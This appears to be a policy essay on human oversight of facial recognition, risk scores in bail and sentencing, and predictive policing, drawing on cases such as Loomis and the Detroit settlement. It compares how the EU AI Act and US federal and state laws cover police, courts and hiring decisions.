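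The case of Angela Lipps of Tennessee shows how little police may check a facial recognition match before making an arrest. In July 2025 US marshals arrested her at gunpoint while she was babysitting four young children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). The warrant came from Fargo, North Dakota. She spent about six months in jail and is suing the city and a detective for $10 million. Her complaint alleges that police treated the match as probable cause without corroborating it, McConvey reports in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026). Yu and Wessler say that police appear not to have investigated whether she could have been in the right state.

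Reviewers can also miss obvious differences in body size and shape. Yu and Wessler describe a woman whom Detroit police arrested when she was eight months pregnant, and a New York man who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect.

### Detroit's rules since 2024

Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000, according to White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, and agreed to change its procedures. The agreement is attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024). Its main rules are these:

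- Police may search only still images, and only when investigating a homicide, robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault or first-degree home invasion.
- A second examiner and a supervisor must confirm each lead. The report must disclose flaws in the image and give the dates of any other photographs of the same person in the database.
- A lead alone cannot justify a photo line-up. A supervisor must first ensure that there is independent, reliable evidence against the suspect.
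- Only someone who saw the culprit in person may view a line-up, and the officer who presents it must not know which photograph shows the suspect.
- Police may not make an arrest or request a warrant based only on a lead and a line-up. They need additional independent evidence, such as DNA or phone data.
- Two commanding officers must approve an arrest or warrant request in writing.

Several of these rules would have stopped the case against Williams. Police could not have used facial recognition to search for a shoplifter, and the security consultant could not have viewed the line-up. The report would have listed his current licence photograph, which might have led someone to ask why the software had not matched it.

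The rule on independent evidence is the most important because it can catch a mistake that every examiner has missed. Even if two examiners and a supervisor all think the faces match, police must still find separate evidence connecting the person to the crime.

Detroit also had to train its officers and audit arrests and warrants since 2017 that followed a facial recognition lead. It had to tell the prosecutor about any that lacked independent evidence. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) adds that defence lawyers must be told when police used the technology. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028. After that, the department may propose weaker rules to the city's police commissioners.

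### The EU's two-person rule

Article 14(5) of the AI Act requires two people to separately confirm a remote biometric match. On its ordinary meaning, this rule would cover searching a database for a face from security footage. Both people must have competence, training and authority. Under Recital 73, one of them may be the system's operator, and an automatic log of the two checks may be sufficient.

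Williams's case shows why the word "separately" matters. Two state police employees had approved his match, so it would count as verified under a lax reading of the rule. Under a stricter reading, the supervisor would have had to compare the faces independently, preferably using the full list of candidates and without knowing whom the examiner had chosen. Research on face matching supports the stricter reading. But even two careful people can agree on a look-alike, and Article 14(5) does not require them to find any other evidence.

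EU or national law can also lift the rule for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be "disproportionate", a term the Act does not define. A country might reasonably make this exception for an urgent night-time search for a kidnapped child, when no second trained examiner is available. It could also try to exempt routine police searches to save money, although the proportionality test should make that harder to justify. Police are among the main users of this technology, so the rule's value depends heavily on how national legislators use the exception.

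If they do use it, the other duties still apply, including Article 26's ban on adverse decisions based solely on a match from recorded footage. Article 26 also requires a court or similar authority to approve the use of such a system in an investigation, but not for the initial identification of a suspect from objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. A search like the one that produced Williams's name would probably be exempt. A police force could also argue, as Detroit did, that it did not rely solely on the match because it also used a line-up.

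### The American patchwork

Federal rules for federal agencies do not bind local police, so protection in the United States depends on where an investigation takes place. Yu and Wessler report that more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions, including San Francisco and Boston, have banned police from using facial recognition. Indiana has a law similar to Detroit's rule that a facial recognition lead and a line-up are not enough for a warrant. Maryland's law, in force since October 2024, limits searches to listed crimes and prohibits using a match as the only basis for probable cause.

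Many other police departments have only an internal policy that a match is only an investigative lead. The ACLU of Maryland writes that police had received this warning in most of the known wrongful arrests. Officers are warned not to rely on the match, but they are often still free to choose a line-up as the next step.

The Constitution provides some protection everywhere by requiring probable cause for an arrest. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Osorio's lawsuit proceed and ruled that police may not arrest someone based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge also refused, at this stage, to give the detective immunity. The ruling makes it riskier for officers to rely on a match alone. But it does not bind judges elsewhere or settle how much corroboration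 is enough, and people can sue only after they have been arrested.

Rules for police searches can also fail to cover searches run by others. In Kimberlee Williams's case, a bank investigator sent an image to an email list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list replied with her name. One Maryland police force learned only that software had identified her, and two others were told that she had been "recognized". A similar problem arose in Reno, where the match came from a private security system (Burt, 2026, *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*). A duty to find independent evidence should therefore apply no matter who ran the search.

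### The case for using it

Police have good reasons to want this technology. A detective with a clear image of a killer but no name may have no lead to follow. O'Neill (2019), then New York's police commissioner, wrote in *How Facial Recognition Makes You Safer* that detectives had requested 7,024 searches in 2018. These produced possible matches in 1,851 cases and led to 998 arrests, some for murder and rape. The figures do not show how many of those arrests were correct, or how many suspects police would have found anyway.

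Relying on eyewitnesses instead of facial recognition also leads to errors. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, reports that mistaken identifications by eyewitnesses contributed to about 69% of the American convictions that DNA evidence later overturned. A face search could sometimes correct such a mistake by pointing to somebody else. But eyewitness error also weakens the police argument, because police repeatedly sought no confirmation other than an eyewitness.

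Requiring independent evidence lets police keep using facial recognition for leads, but it can delay the arrest of a guilty person. Suppose a camera records a robber's face, a search finds the right man and the victim recognises him, but there is no DNA, phone data or stolen property. Under Detroit's rules the police cannot arrest him yet, and he may rob someone else. However, the officers know only that he resembles the robber, and in a database of millions several innocent people may resemble the robber just as closely.

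## Risk scores in policing, bail and sentencing

Courts and police also use risk scores, which are software estimates of how likely someone is to offend, reoffend or miss a court date. Judges seem well placed to oversee these scores because they have legal training and a file on the defendant, hear from lawyers on both sides, and can ignore the software. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) is the best-known American test of whether those advantages are enough.

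Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing him, the judge received a report that included scores from COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate three risks from one to ten: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three.

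The report warned that risk scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor still cited them as a factor in choosing the sentence. The judge refused probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under earlier supervision and the scores, which he took as evidence of an "extremely high risk to re-offend". The sentences totaled eleven years, six of them in confinement.

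### What Loomis objected to and why he lost

Loomis argued that he could not check whether the scores were accurate, because Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret and did not disclose how it weighted each factor. The court replied that he had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, and could have corrected any wrong answer. Correcting answers would help a defendant whose file included someone else's arrest, but not one whose answers were all correct and whose risk the formula still overestimated.

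He also argued that he was entitled to an individual sentence, whereas COMPAS predicts how groups behave. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will get a medium or high violence score even if they have never committed a violent offence. The court agreed that a sentence determined by the score would raise constitutional problems, but it allowed judges to weigh the score alongside other evidence.

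Finally, he objected that COMPAS took gender into account. The court accepted that men reoffend more often on average and that ignoring gender would therefore make the scores less accurate for both sexes. It also found no proof that the judge had relied on gender.

Loomis lost mainly because the judge had other reasons for the sentence. At a later hearing, the judge said the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS.

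### The limits and the warnings

The court ruled that judges may not use a COMPAS score to decide whether to imprison someone or to set the length of a sentence, and may not make it the deciding factor when judging whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

Any report with COMPAS scores must now carry these limits and a set of written warnings:

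- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it calculates the scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk.
- The program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had completed a study of its accuracy in Wisconsin.
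- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The limits are hard to apply together because, for a defendant like Loomis, the alternative to supervision in the community is prison. A judge may not use the score to decide on prison, but may use it as one factor in deciding whether supervision is safe.

The warnings also give a judge little to act on. A judge who reads that scores may be too high for minority offenders does not learn whether a particular defendant's score is too high, or by how much. In the European Commission's hiring experiment, warning participants that a program could lead to discrimination did not make them more sceptical of it.

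### Was the judge an effective overseer?

The judge had full authority and knew a good deal about Loomis but very little about COMPAS. A defence expert testified that the court did not even know whether the program compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the Supreme Court had the same problem. It had refused Northpointe's offer to explain COMPAS in a written brief, then repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the program worked and got few answers. She would have required judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record.

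The judge said he had used the scores to corroborate his own assessment. But the scores are based largely on criminal history, which he had already considered, so they added less independent support than he may have thought. A line-up held after a facial recognition match has the same weakness.

Nobody can check the sentencing judge's statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without the COMPAS score. It is plausible, because Loomis had at least twelve earlier arrests and had repeatedly gone back into custody while on parole. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it, but it is just as hard to check which of the two a judge has done.

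### What judges do with scores

Only studies of many cases can show whether risk scores change decisions. Reviewing this research in *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) concludes that AI tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

An early example is a 2011 Kentucky law that required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail and made release without a money payment the default for people with low or moderate scores. Judges could depart from the default if they gave a reason. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) studied more than a million criminal cases from before and after the change. Judges set bail quite differently at first, but the number of people released rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. Similarly, when a large Texas county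 introduced a risk assessment policy overnight, pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but the reduction did not last beyond two months.

Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that Kentucky judges overrode the new default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Judges in counties with larger white populations also followed the default more closely. Racial gaps in initial bail decisions therefore grew, even though the default was the same for everyone. Stevenson found no effect on racial gaps in detention after accounting for regional trends. The two findings are compatible because some defendants assigned money bail pay it and go home.

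### The Dane County experiment

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. The PSA uses nine factors, covering age and criminal history, to estimate whether someone will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A separate formula turns the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or release on a signature. According to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*, the court commissioners who decided on release saw the PSA in half of initial appearances and did not have to follow it.

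If a judge demands cash bail from someone, nobody can observe how that person would have behaved if released on a signature. The trial's random assignment still allows a comparison of decisions made with and without the score, because both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released. If judges who see the score release ten more of these people per thousand on a signature, they must be imposing unnecessary cash bail on ten fewer.

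*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) applied this reasoning to 1,891 cases from the trial's interim data. The percentages below come from the paper's counts.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36% | 35% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25% | 26% |
| Judge's decision differed from the recommendation | 30% | 24% |

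Seeing the PSA's recommendation made judges somewhat more likely to agree with it, but their decisions did not become significantly more accurate. They imposed cash bail more often when the PSA recommended it and less often when it did not, so the overall rate hardly changed. In the American hiring experiment, by contrast, participants almost copied the software's choices.

A score can still decide individual cases in ways that an average does not show. PBS Wisconsin describes a Dane County hearing for a man who had missed a court date and had three pending cases, one over an alleged assault on his fiancée. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash. The official called it "a close call" and released him on a signature, to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". The decision may have been right, but the score seems to have settled it.

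The human decisions were better than following the recommendation alone, which would have meant cash bail for many more people who would have stayed out of trouble. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a large language model in place of the judge, and it too did worse than the judge. But the recommendation may be harsh because of the formula rather than the scores. The formula reflects how much risk local officials were willing to accept, and a more lenient version would have led to cash bail for fewer people. The results also come from one county and may differ in the complete data.

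An earlier analysis of the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found no substantial effect on racial differences. But it found suggestive evidence that judges who saw the PSA became more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men with high scores. The PSA does not use gender, so any such gap would have come from how judges used the scores.

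### Could an algorithm do better than judges?

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues gave a much more favourable estimate of what software could do. They trained a program on several years of arrests in New York City, where judges could legally consider only whether a defendant would return to court. Nobody could observe whether jailed defendants would have returned, so the researchers used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. They started with defendants whom lenient judges had released, used the program to choose which of them to detain, and compared the results with those of stricter judges who saw similar defendants.

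In this simulation, the program could have cut missed court dates by about 25% without jailing more people, or jailed about 42% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. One reason was that judges had released nearly half of the defendants the program placed in the riskiest 1%.

The Dane County result does not refute this, because the programs differed. Kleinberg and colleagues built theirs from a very large set of local cases and set its threshold to match the judges' own detention rate. The PSA is a simple points system, and the Dane County formula was stricter than the judges. However, the New York estimate assumes that the program decides by itself. If it only advises judges, as the law requires almost everywhere, the gain depends on when they follow the advice. Kentucky's experience suggests that much of the gain could disappear.

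### When departures from a score help

A judge should depart from a score when she knows something relevant that it leaves out. Suppose a man missed two court dates last year because he was in hospital. The score counts two failures to appear, but his medical records show that those absences are weak evidence that he will miss the next date. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases for reasons of this kind, and Northpointe encouraged them in its own guide to override it.

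Judges add error when they depart from a score's recommendation because of something that doesn't predict behaviour, such as a defendant's manner in court or a recent crime in the news. They also have a reason to override lenient recommendations more readily than harsh ones. If a judge releases someone who then commits a murder, the public will know who made the decision, but nobody can identify a defendant she detained who would have committed no crime if released.

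*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, 2023) compared judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's recommendations. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness, apparently because they made better use of information the algorithm lacked. A law that simply lets every judge override the algorithm will therefore have very different results from one courtroom to the next.

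Overrides can also introduce bias when the recommendation is unbiased. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white defendants have the same moderate risk score, and the recommendation for that score is release. If a court overrides the recommendation for 40 of the Black defendants and 30 of the white defendants, it creates a racial disparity that was not in the recommendations.

Courts can find such gaps only if they keep records. Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025), in *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, recommend clarifying the procedures for overriding the PSA and monitoring how overrides affect decisions.

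### A kind of bias that judges cannot correct case by case

The scores may also err differently for different groups. The Loomis court cited an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The analysis found that COMPAS had more often rated Black defendants as high-risk among people who did not reoffend, and white defendants as low-risk among people who did. Northpointe disputed the analysis.

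Part of that disagreement is mathematical. Suppose that 60% of people with high scores reoffend and 20% of people with low scores do, whichever group they belong to. In that sense the score means the same for everyone. But suppose that the groups have different shares of high scores:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with high scores | 75 | 25 |
| People with low scores | 25 | 75 |
| People who reoffend | 50 | 30 |
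| People who do not reoffend | 50 | 70 |
| Non-reoffenders with high scores | 30 (60%) | 10 (14%) |

A harmless person in group A is about four times as likely to get a high score as a harmless person in group B. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally cannot have both the same meaning and the same error rates for each group. Someone has to decide which kind of unfairness to accept, and a judge deciding one case cannot make that choice for the whole system. The measured reoffending rates may also be misleading, since they usually count new arrests, and police arrest more people where they patrol more.

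Secrecy is also hard to justify when a complex tool may be no more accurate than a simple one. Abrahamson cited a study in which four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests) predicted new arrests as well as COMPAS did. A judge could understand and question these four facts.

### Why the EU covers police and courts

Recital 59 of the AI Act justifies listing law enforcement on the grounds that police hold more power than the people they deal with and that a mistake can lead to surveillance, arrest or the loss of liberty. Recital 61 covers courts because of AI's potential impact on democracy, the rule of law and the right to a fair trial. It adds that AI may support judges but that final decisions must remain "a human-driven activity". Recitals explain a law but do not create duties, so Recital 61 does not by itself require judges to do anything.

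The European Commission's draft guidelines give several examples of high-risk scores, including a police score for detained young suspects, tools that help probation officers advise on parole, and a criminal court's estimate of whether someone will reoffend. All of these evaluate individuals, so the profiling exception prevents the filter from applying to them. The filter can still apply to a program that only gathers old convictions and probation reports into a case file.

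The Commission also classifies victim-assessment tools as high-risk, because officers may withhold protection from a woman who has reported domestic violence if they trust software that underestimates the danger to her. Overseers need to review low scores as well as high ones to catch this mistake.

For courts, the listed use covers software that helps a judge interpret facts or law, or apply the law to a case, such as a program that drafts judgments. It excludes clerical tools, such as software that makes transcripts or assigns cases to judges. The Commission accepts that errors in a transcript may affect people's rights, but the software's intended purpose is only to record what people said.

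### The ban on predicting crime from a profile

Some predictions are unlawful even with human oversight. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has banned AI that predicts solely from profiling or personality traits whether a person will commit a crime. For example, police may not use AI to rank a town's residents as likely burglars from only their age, income and friends, even if an experienced officer reviews every name.

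The ban does not apply when AI supports a human assessment that is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Under the draft guidelines, a score produced after a lawful arrest or conviction is therefore usually classified as high-risk rather than banned.

That is a reasonable place for the boundary because it protects people whom nobody has reason to suspect. But a risk score given after an arrest still predicts future crime from how similar people behaved, as it would have before the arrest. Good evidence that a man stole a car last week does not make a prediction about next year any more specific to him.

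The Commission also seems to stretch the exception. In one of its examples, police searching for a missing child use software that profiles registered sex offenders living nearby to suggest suspects. The Commission treats this as high-risk rather than banned because past crimes and other verifiable facts support the assessment. An old conviction is a verifiable fact, but it does not link anyone to this disappearance. Police could reasonably want such a tool in an emergency, but the example makes it harder to tell what the ban forbids.

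### Maps that predict where crime will happen

Software that assesses crime risk for places rather than people falls outside the Act's law enforcement entries. The Commission's examples include neighbourhood burglary forecasts and maps that give neighbourhoods "criminality scores", provided that the software does not profile individuals. The Commission reasons that a prediction about a district applies to everyone there and does not evaluate anyone in particular.

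This works well for a program that predicts where a concert crowd will become dangerous. It works less well for software that tells officers where to patrol, because those officers then stop, question and search individuals. If police stop a teenager three times in a month because he lives in a marked area, the software has affected him as an individual, even though it never processed his name.

The data can also reinforce themselves. Suppose that people in two neighbourhoods use drugs equally often, but police patrol the first twice as much and record twice as many offences there. Software trained on those records will send more patrols to the first neighbourhood, where officers will find more offences. Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016) simulated this in *To Predict and Serve?* by applying a published policing algorithm to drug crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would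 have directed police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

That was a simulation, and records of drug offences depend especially heavily on where officers go, because police discover most of these offences themselves. Victims report most burglaries and car thefts, so those records depend less on patrols. In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasek and George Mohler (2018) compared patrols guided by an algorithm with patrols guided by a human analyst's maps. They found no significant difference in the share of arrests by race or ethnicity. Two of them had helped to found the company that sold the software, but random assignment makes the comparison fairly strong. It shows that the software was no more biased than the analyst, but not whether both sent police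 to the wrong places.

The benefits are also uncertain. An earlier report on trials in Los Angeles and in Kent, England, found that the algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did. But the news organisation The Markup (2023) checked 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 1% matched a reported crime of the predicted type. A low rate is not surprising for a small area during a single shift, and a patrol may deter the predicted crime, but police who act on such predictions will mostly meet people who are doing nothing wrong.

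The evidence supports treating software that directs patrols to small areas as high-risk, at least where the training data consist mainly of offences that police discovered themselves, but it does not support treating every crime map that way. The useful form of oversight here is system-wide monitoring, which means comparing months of patrols, stops and reported crimes across neighbourhoods. Under the draft guidelines, the AI Act would not require this monitoring.

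### State laws on AI in criminal courts

When the Wisconsin court decided Loomis, Kentucky already required judges to consider risk assessments at sentencing, and Ohio and Pennsylvania had laws providing for them. Virginia instead passed an act in 2025 requiring human involvement in a wide range of criminal justice decisions.

Cliff Hayes, who sponsored the bill, wanted to prevent over-reliance on tools that often have "biases and lack of transparency", according to WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025). An earlier version of the bill (Virginia General Assembly, 2025) would have banned any decision based "solely on the basis" of an AI tool's recommendation or prediction. Governor Glenn Youngkin returned the bill with a recommendation on human oversight, according to *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes* (2025) in The JCR, a court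 reporters' publication.

The final version, in the Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025), took effect on 1 July 2025. Decisions on pretrial detention, prosecution, sentencing, probation and parole must be made by the official responsible for them, and none may be made "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". Defendants may challenge the use of an AI recommendation in any way existing law permits. The act defines an AI tool to include any algorithm that analyses data and produces recommendations or predictions, so it should cover simple points systems such as the PSA as well as machine learning.

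The change of wording probably weakened the act. Suppose a judge hears forty bail cases in a morning and detains everyone with a high score without considering anything else. The earlier text would have forbidden this, because the score would be the only basis for each decision. The final text requires a human decision-maker to be involved, and the judge clearly is. It also requires that person to make the decision. A defence lawyer could argue that the judge has not really done so, but the act does not define what making a decision involves. Nor does it require training, reasons or any record of how the judge used the score. The Loomis ruling is stricter, because a Wisconsin judge must explain what else supports the sentence.

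Virginia's act also does not mention arrests, searches or patrols. A police department there could use software to decide whom to stop, and the human involvement rule would apply only once the case reached one of the listed stages.

Idaho instead addressed secrecy with a 2019 law that gives defendants the right to see the calculations and data behind their own pretrial risk scores. The law also opens the records used to build and test the tools to public inspection, and bars developers from claiming trade secrecy to withhold any of this information. A similar rule for sentencing would have met Loomis's first objection to his sentence, but Idaho's law applies only before trial.

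## Where the EU and US lists agree and differ

The EU's AI Act puts police and criminal courts on the same list as employers and schools. Broad US state rules on automated decisions, such as Colorado's SB 26-189 and California's privacy rules, leave out police and criminal courts, though Virginia and Idaho passed separate laws for AI in criminal cases.

### California's privacy rules

California's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), wrote its rules on automated decisions under the state's consumer privacy act. They apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. CPPA (2026) defines substantial replacement as using an output to make a decision "without human involvement". A reviewer's work counts as involvement only if she:

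- knows how to interpret and use the output;
- reviews and analyses the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
- has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

If a manager meets all three conditions, the rules on automated decisions do not apply. A manager who clicks "agree" without opening the file fails the second condition. One who reads every file but nearly always accepts the software's output seems to meet all three, even if she accepts it because of automation bias.

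This gives businesses a reason to add a reviewer. Littler advises employers that a vendor's tool "might enable human review, thereby avoiding application" of the rules. Adding a reviewer can help applicants if the review is real, but the employer controls whether it is.

An earlier CPPA draft also covered technology used to "substantially facilitate human decisionmaking", which could have included a ranking that a recruiter merely consults. StateScoop reports that Governor Newsom and industry groups urged the agency's board not to overregulate AI.

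The rules cover "significant decisions", which provide or deny someone a job or contract work, pay, education, housing, financial services or health care. Before using the technology to make such a decision, a business must explain what the technology is for and how it works. It must then either let people opt out and have the decision made another way, or let them appeal to a person who can overturn it. The reviewer must consider any information they submit.

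Hiring and admissions have a large exception. A business need not offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the software only to assess how well someone would perform, and the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. No one outside the business has to confirm that the software works or that it does not unlawfully discriminate. Applicants still have the right to an explanation of how the software processed their data and what it produced, but they may have no right to a human decision.

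The duties on automated decisions begin on 1 January 2027, according to CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). Risk assessments have been compulsory since January 2026. They cover both automated significant decisions and software that infers a worker's or student's ability or behaviour from systematic observation, even if a person makes every decision. An employer that estimates performance from keystrokes must therefore weigh the privacy risks against the benefits.

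As Zweifel-Keegan explains, these duties apply only to businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. Government bodies and many non-profits are exempt, so the education rules do not cover the state's public universities or, probably, most of its private ones, which are usually non-profits.

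### The four lists compared

The table compares which uses each law covers. It does not compare whom each law binds or how much a decision must depend on the software for the law to apply. "Partly covered" means that the law covers only some forms of the use, or that an exception can remove the human check.

| Use | AI Act | M-25-21 | Colorado SB 26-189 | California privacy rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
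| Hiring | Covered | Covered | Covered | Partly covered |
| Dismissal | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Admissions | Covered | Partly covered | Covered | Partly covered |
| Grading | Covered | Partly covered | Partly covered | Partly covered |
| Exam monitoring | Covered | Partly covered | Partly covered | Partly covered |
| Police identification | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
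| Crime prediction | Partly covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Bail and sentencing | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Every list includes employment, and all but one include access to education. The exception is M-25-21, the White House memorandum to federal agencies, which covers education only through its general definition of high-impact AI.

Every list includes employment, but that is weaker evidence than it looks that hiring and dismissal are the riskiest uses. They may all include it partly because employment is the one area where all four sets of rule-makers have authority over many decision-makers. The federal government is a very large employer, and the EU and the states can regulate private employers.

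The lists also differ on hiring. The AI Act covers targeted job advertisements, whereas Colorado and California exclude advertising. California includes contract work, which Colorado leaves out. If an app drops a driver without any human involvement, she may therefore be able to appeal under California's privacy rules, although the No Robo Bosses Act probably does not protect her.

The US laws usually cover grading and exam monitoring only when they lead to a more serious decision. California covers decisions to award a diploma and to suspend or expel a student, but not ordinary marks. California's list is wider than the EU's in one respect. CPPA gives the example of software that screens students' work for plagiarism to decide whether to suspend them, while the AI Act's entry on cheating covers only supervised tests.

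M-25-21 covers all crime forecasts, including maps of where crime is likely, which the AI Act mostly leaves out. A use can also be missing from the EU's high-risk list because the EU considers it too dangerous to allow. For example, the CPPA requires employers to conduct a risk assessment if they use emotion recognition on recorded interviews to decide whom to hire. The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work would probably forbid this.

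The laws also define the software differently. M-25-21 excludes programs that only follow rules written by people, and the AI Act probably does too. California's and Colorado's definitions are broad enough to include them.

### Why state consumer laws leave out police and courts

Colorado's act and California's rules do not cover arrests or bail. The simplest explanation is that Colorado's act is a consumer protection law and California's rules bind for-profit businesses. Suspects and defendants are not customers of the police or the courts, so neither law was a natural place to regulate those decisions.

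The other two lists also reflect the powers of those who issued them. The president can instruct federal agencies, which include the FBI and the prison service but few schools. This is consistent with M-25-21 having a long entry on law enforcement and none on education. M-25-21 also names bail and sentencing, but it does not bind federal judges, who are outside the executive branch. The AI Act regulates a product wherever anyone in the EU sells or uses it, and it binds public bodies as well as firms, so one list could cover both police forces and warehouses.

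American legislators may also have thought that criminal law already protects suspects and defendants. Police need probable cause to arrest someone. A defendant has a right to a lawyer and to a hearing before a judge, and prosecutors must disclose important evidence in the defendant's favour. But a private employer generally owes a rejected applicant neither a hearing nor a reason. On this view, a new right to human review would add more in hiring than in a criminal court.

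This explains the omission better than it justifies it. The probable cause requirement did not stop Robert Williams's arrest, and having a lawyer and a judge did not help Loomis find out how COMPAS worked. Criminal procedure guarantees that people are involved, but not that they understand the software or have evidence independent of it.

Suspects in EU countries, like those in the US, have lawyers, judges and procedural rights, yet EU legislators still put police and courts on their list.

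States can fill the gap with separate laws, as Maryland and Indiana have done for facial recognition and Virginia and Idaho have done for criminal cases. One advantage is that a law written for police can require independent evidence before an arrest, which would make little sense in a general law on automated decisions. But each law covers only the tools or stages its sponsors had in mind, which left gaps in Virginia's and Idaho's laws.

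### One vacancy with 1,000 applicants

The laws also differ in what happens when a person is already involved. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and software ranks them by suitability. A recruiter reads only the top 50 applications, moves three people up or down the list, and chooses one of the 50. Assume that each law in turn applies to the employer and that all the duties have taken effect.

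Under the AI Act, the employer has the same duties whether the recruiter reads 50 applications or all 1,000, and must assign a competent person to oversee the software. The software profiles applicants, so it cannot qualify for an exemption under the filter. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the recruiter's involvement does not change the software's classification.

The duty may not apply to a federal agency if her own assessment, rather than the ranking, justified the decisions. Kupor calls this test "functional, not formal", so it depends on what she did rather than on her signature. The agency may have a good case for exemption for the 50 applications she read in full.

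Human involvement can also remove the duty in California. The recruiter understood the ranking, read the applications and had the power to change the order, so her decisions about the 50 applicants probably had the human involvement the rules require. If so, the employer does not have to explain the software's role to them under these rules.

In Colorado, the ranking triggers the presumption of material influence, so the employer has to prove that the recruiter's involvement was independent. *Artificial Intelligence*, by the technology law firm ZwillGen, notes that SB 26-189, unlike California's rules, has no general exclusion for decisions a person reviews. The recruiter's three changes would help rebut the presumption, but notes on why she preferred one candidate would help more. The Colorado General Assembly requires employers to keep the records needed to show compliance, and to keep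 them for at least three years.

### Which laws reach the 950 people nobody read?

The recruiter's three changes only reordered applicants the software had already put in the top 50, so they are no evidence that anyone considered the other 950. If the software had ranked an excellent candidate 400th because it misread her job history, the recruiter's work could not have revealed the mistake.

An employer could still describe the whole process as human-led, since a recruiter reviewed the ranking and made the final choice. Whether that description is legally accurate depends on whether the law applies to the vacancy as a whole or to each applicant separately.

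When software ranks 1,000 applicants and a person reviews only the top 50, California's text favours judging human involvement separately for each applicant. It defines a significant decision as one that provides or denies an opportunity, and it requires the reviewer to consider the information relevant to that decision. For the person ranked 400th, that information includes her application, which nobody opened, so the software seems to have rejected her without human involvement. The employer can't know in advance who will reach the top 50, so it would have to notify all 1,000 applicants before using the software. If the hiring exception applies, the 950 who weren't reviewed can find out how the software assessed them but have no right to ask a person to review the decision.

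Kupor's test should give a similar result for a federal agency. No official read the 950 applications, so the ranking is the only basis for rejecting them, and the agency must treat the tool as high-impact and follow the minimum practices. M-25-21 recognises that AI can create risks when it "silently declines to take an action", which fairly describes leaving an applicant at number 400. However, an official might classify the tool by looking only at how the agency handles the shortlist. The 950 applicants would then lose these protections and have little means of discovering why.

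Colorado gives the 950 other applicants the clearest individual right. The software's ranking constrained the employer's choice to 50 people, and the statute expressly counts "constraining" a decision as affecting its outcome. The employer cannot show that anyone independently reviewed the other applications. Within thirty days, it must explain the software's role to each of the 950, who can then ask for a human review. If all of them asked and each review took half an hour, the employer would need 475 hours of staff time and would probably argue that this was not commercially reasonable.

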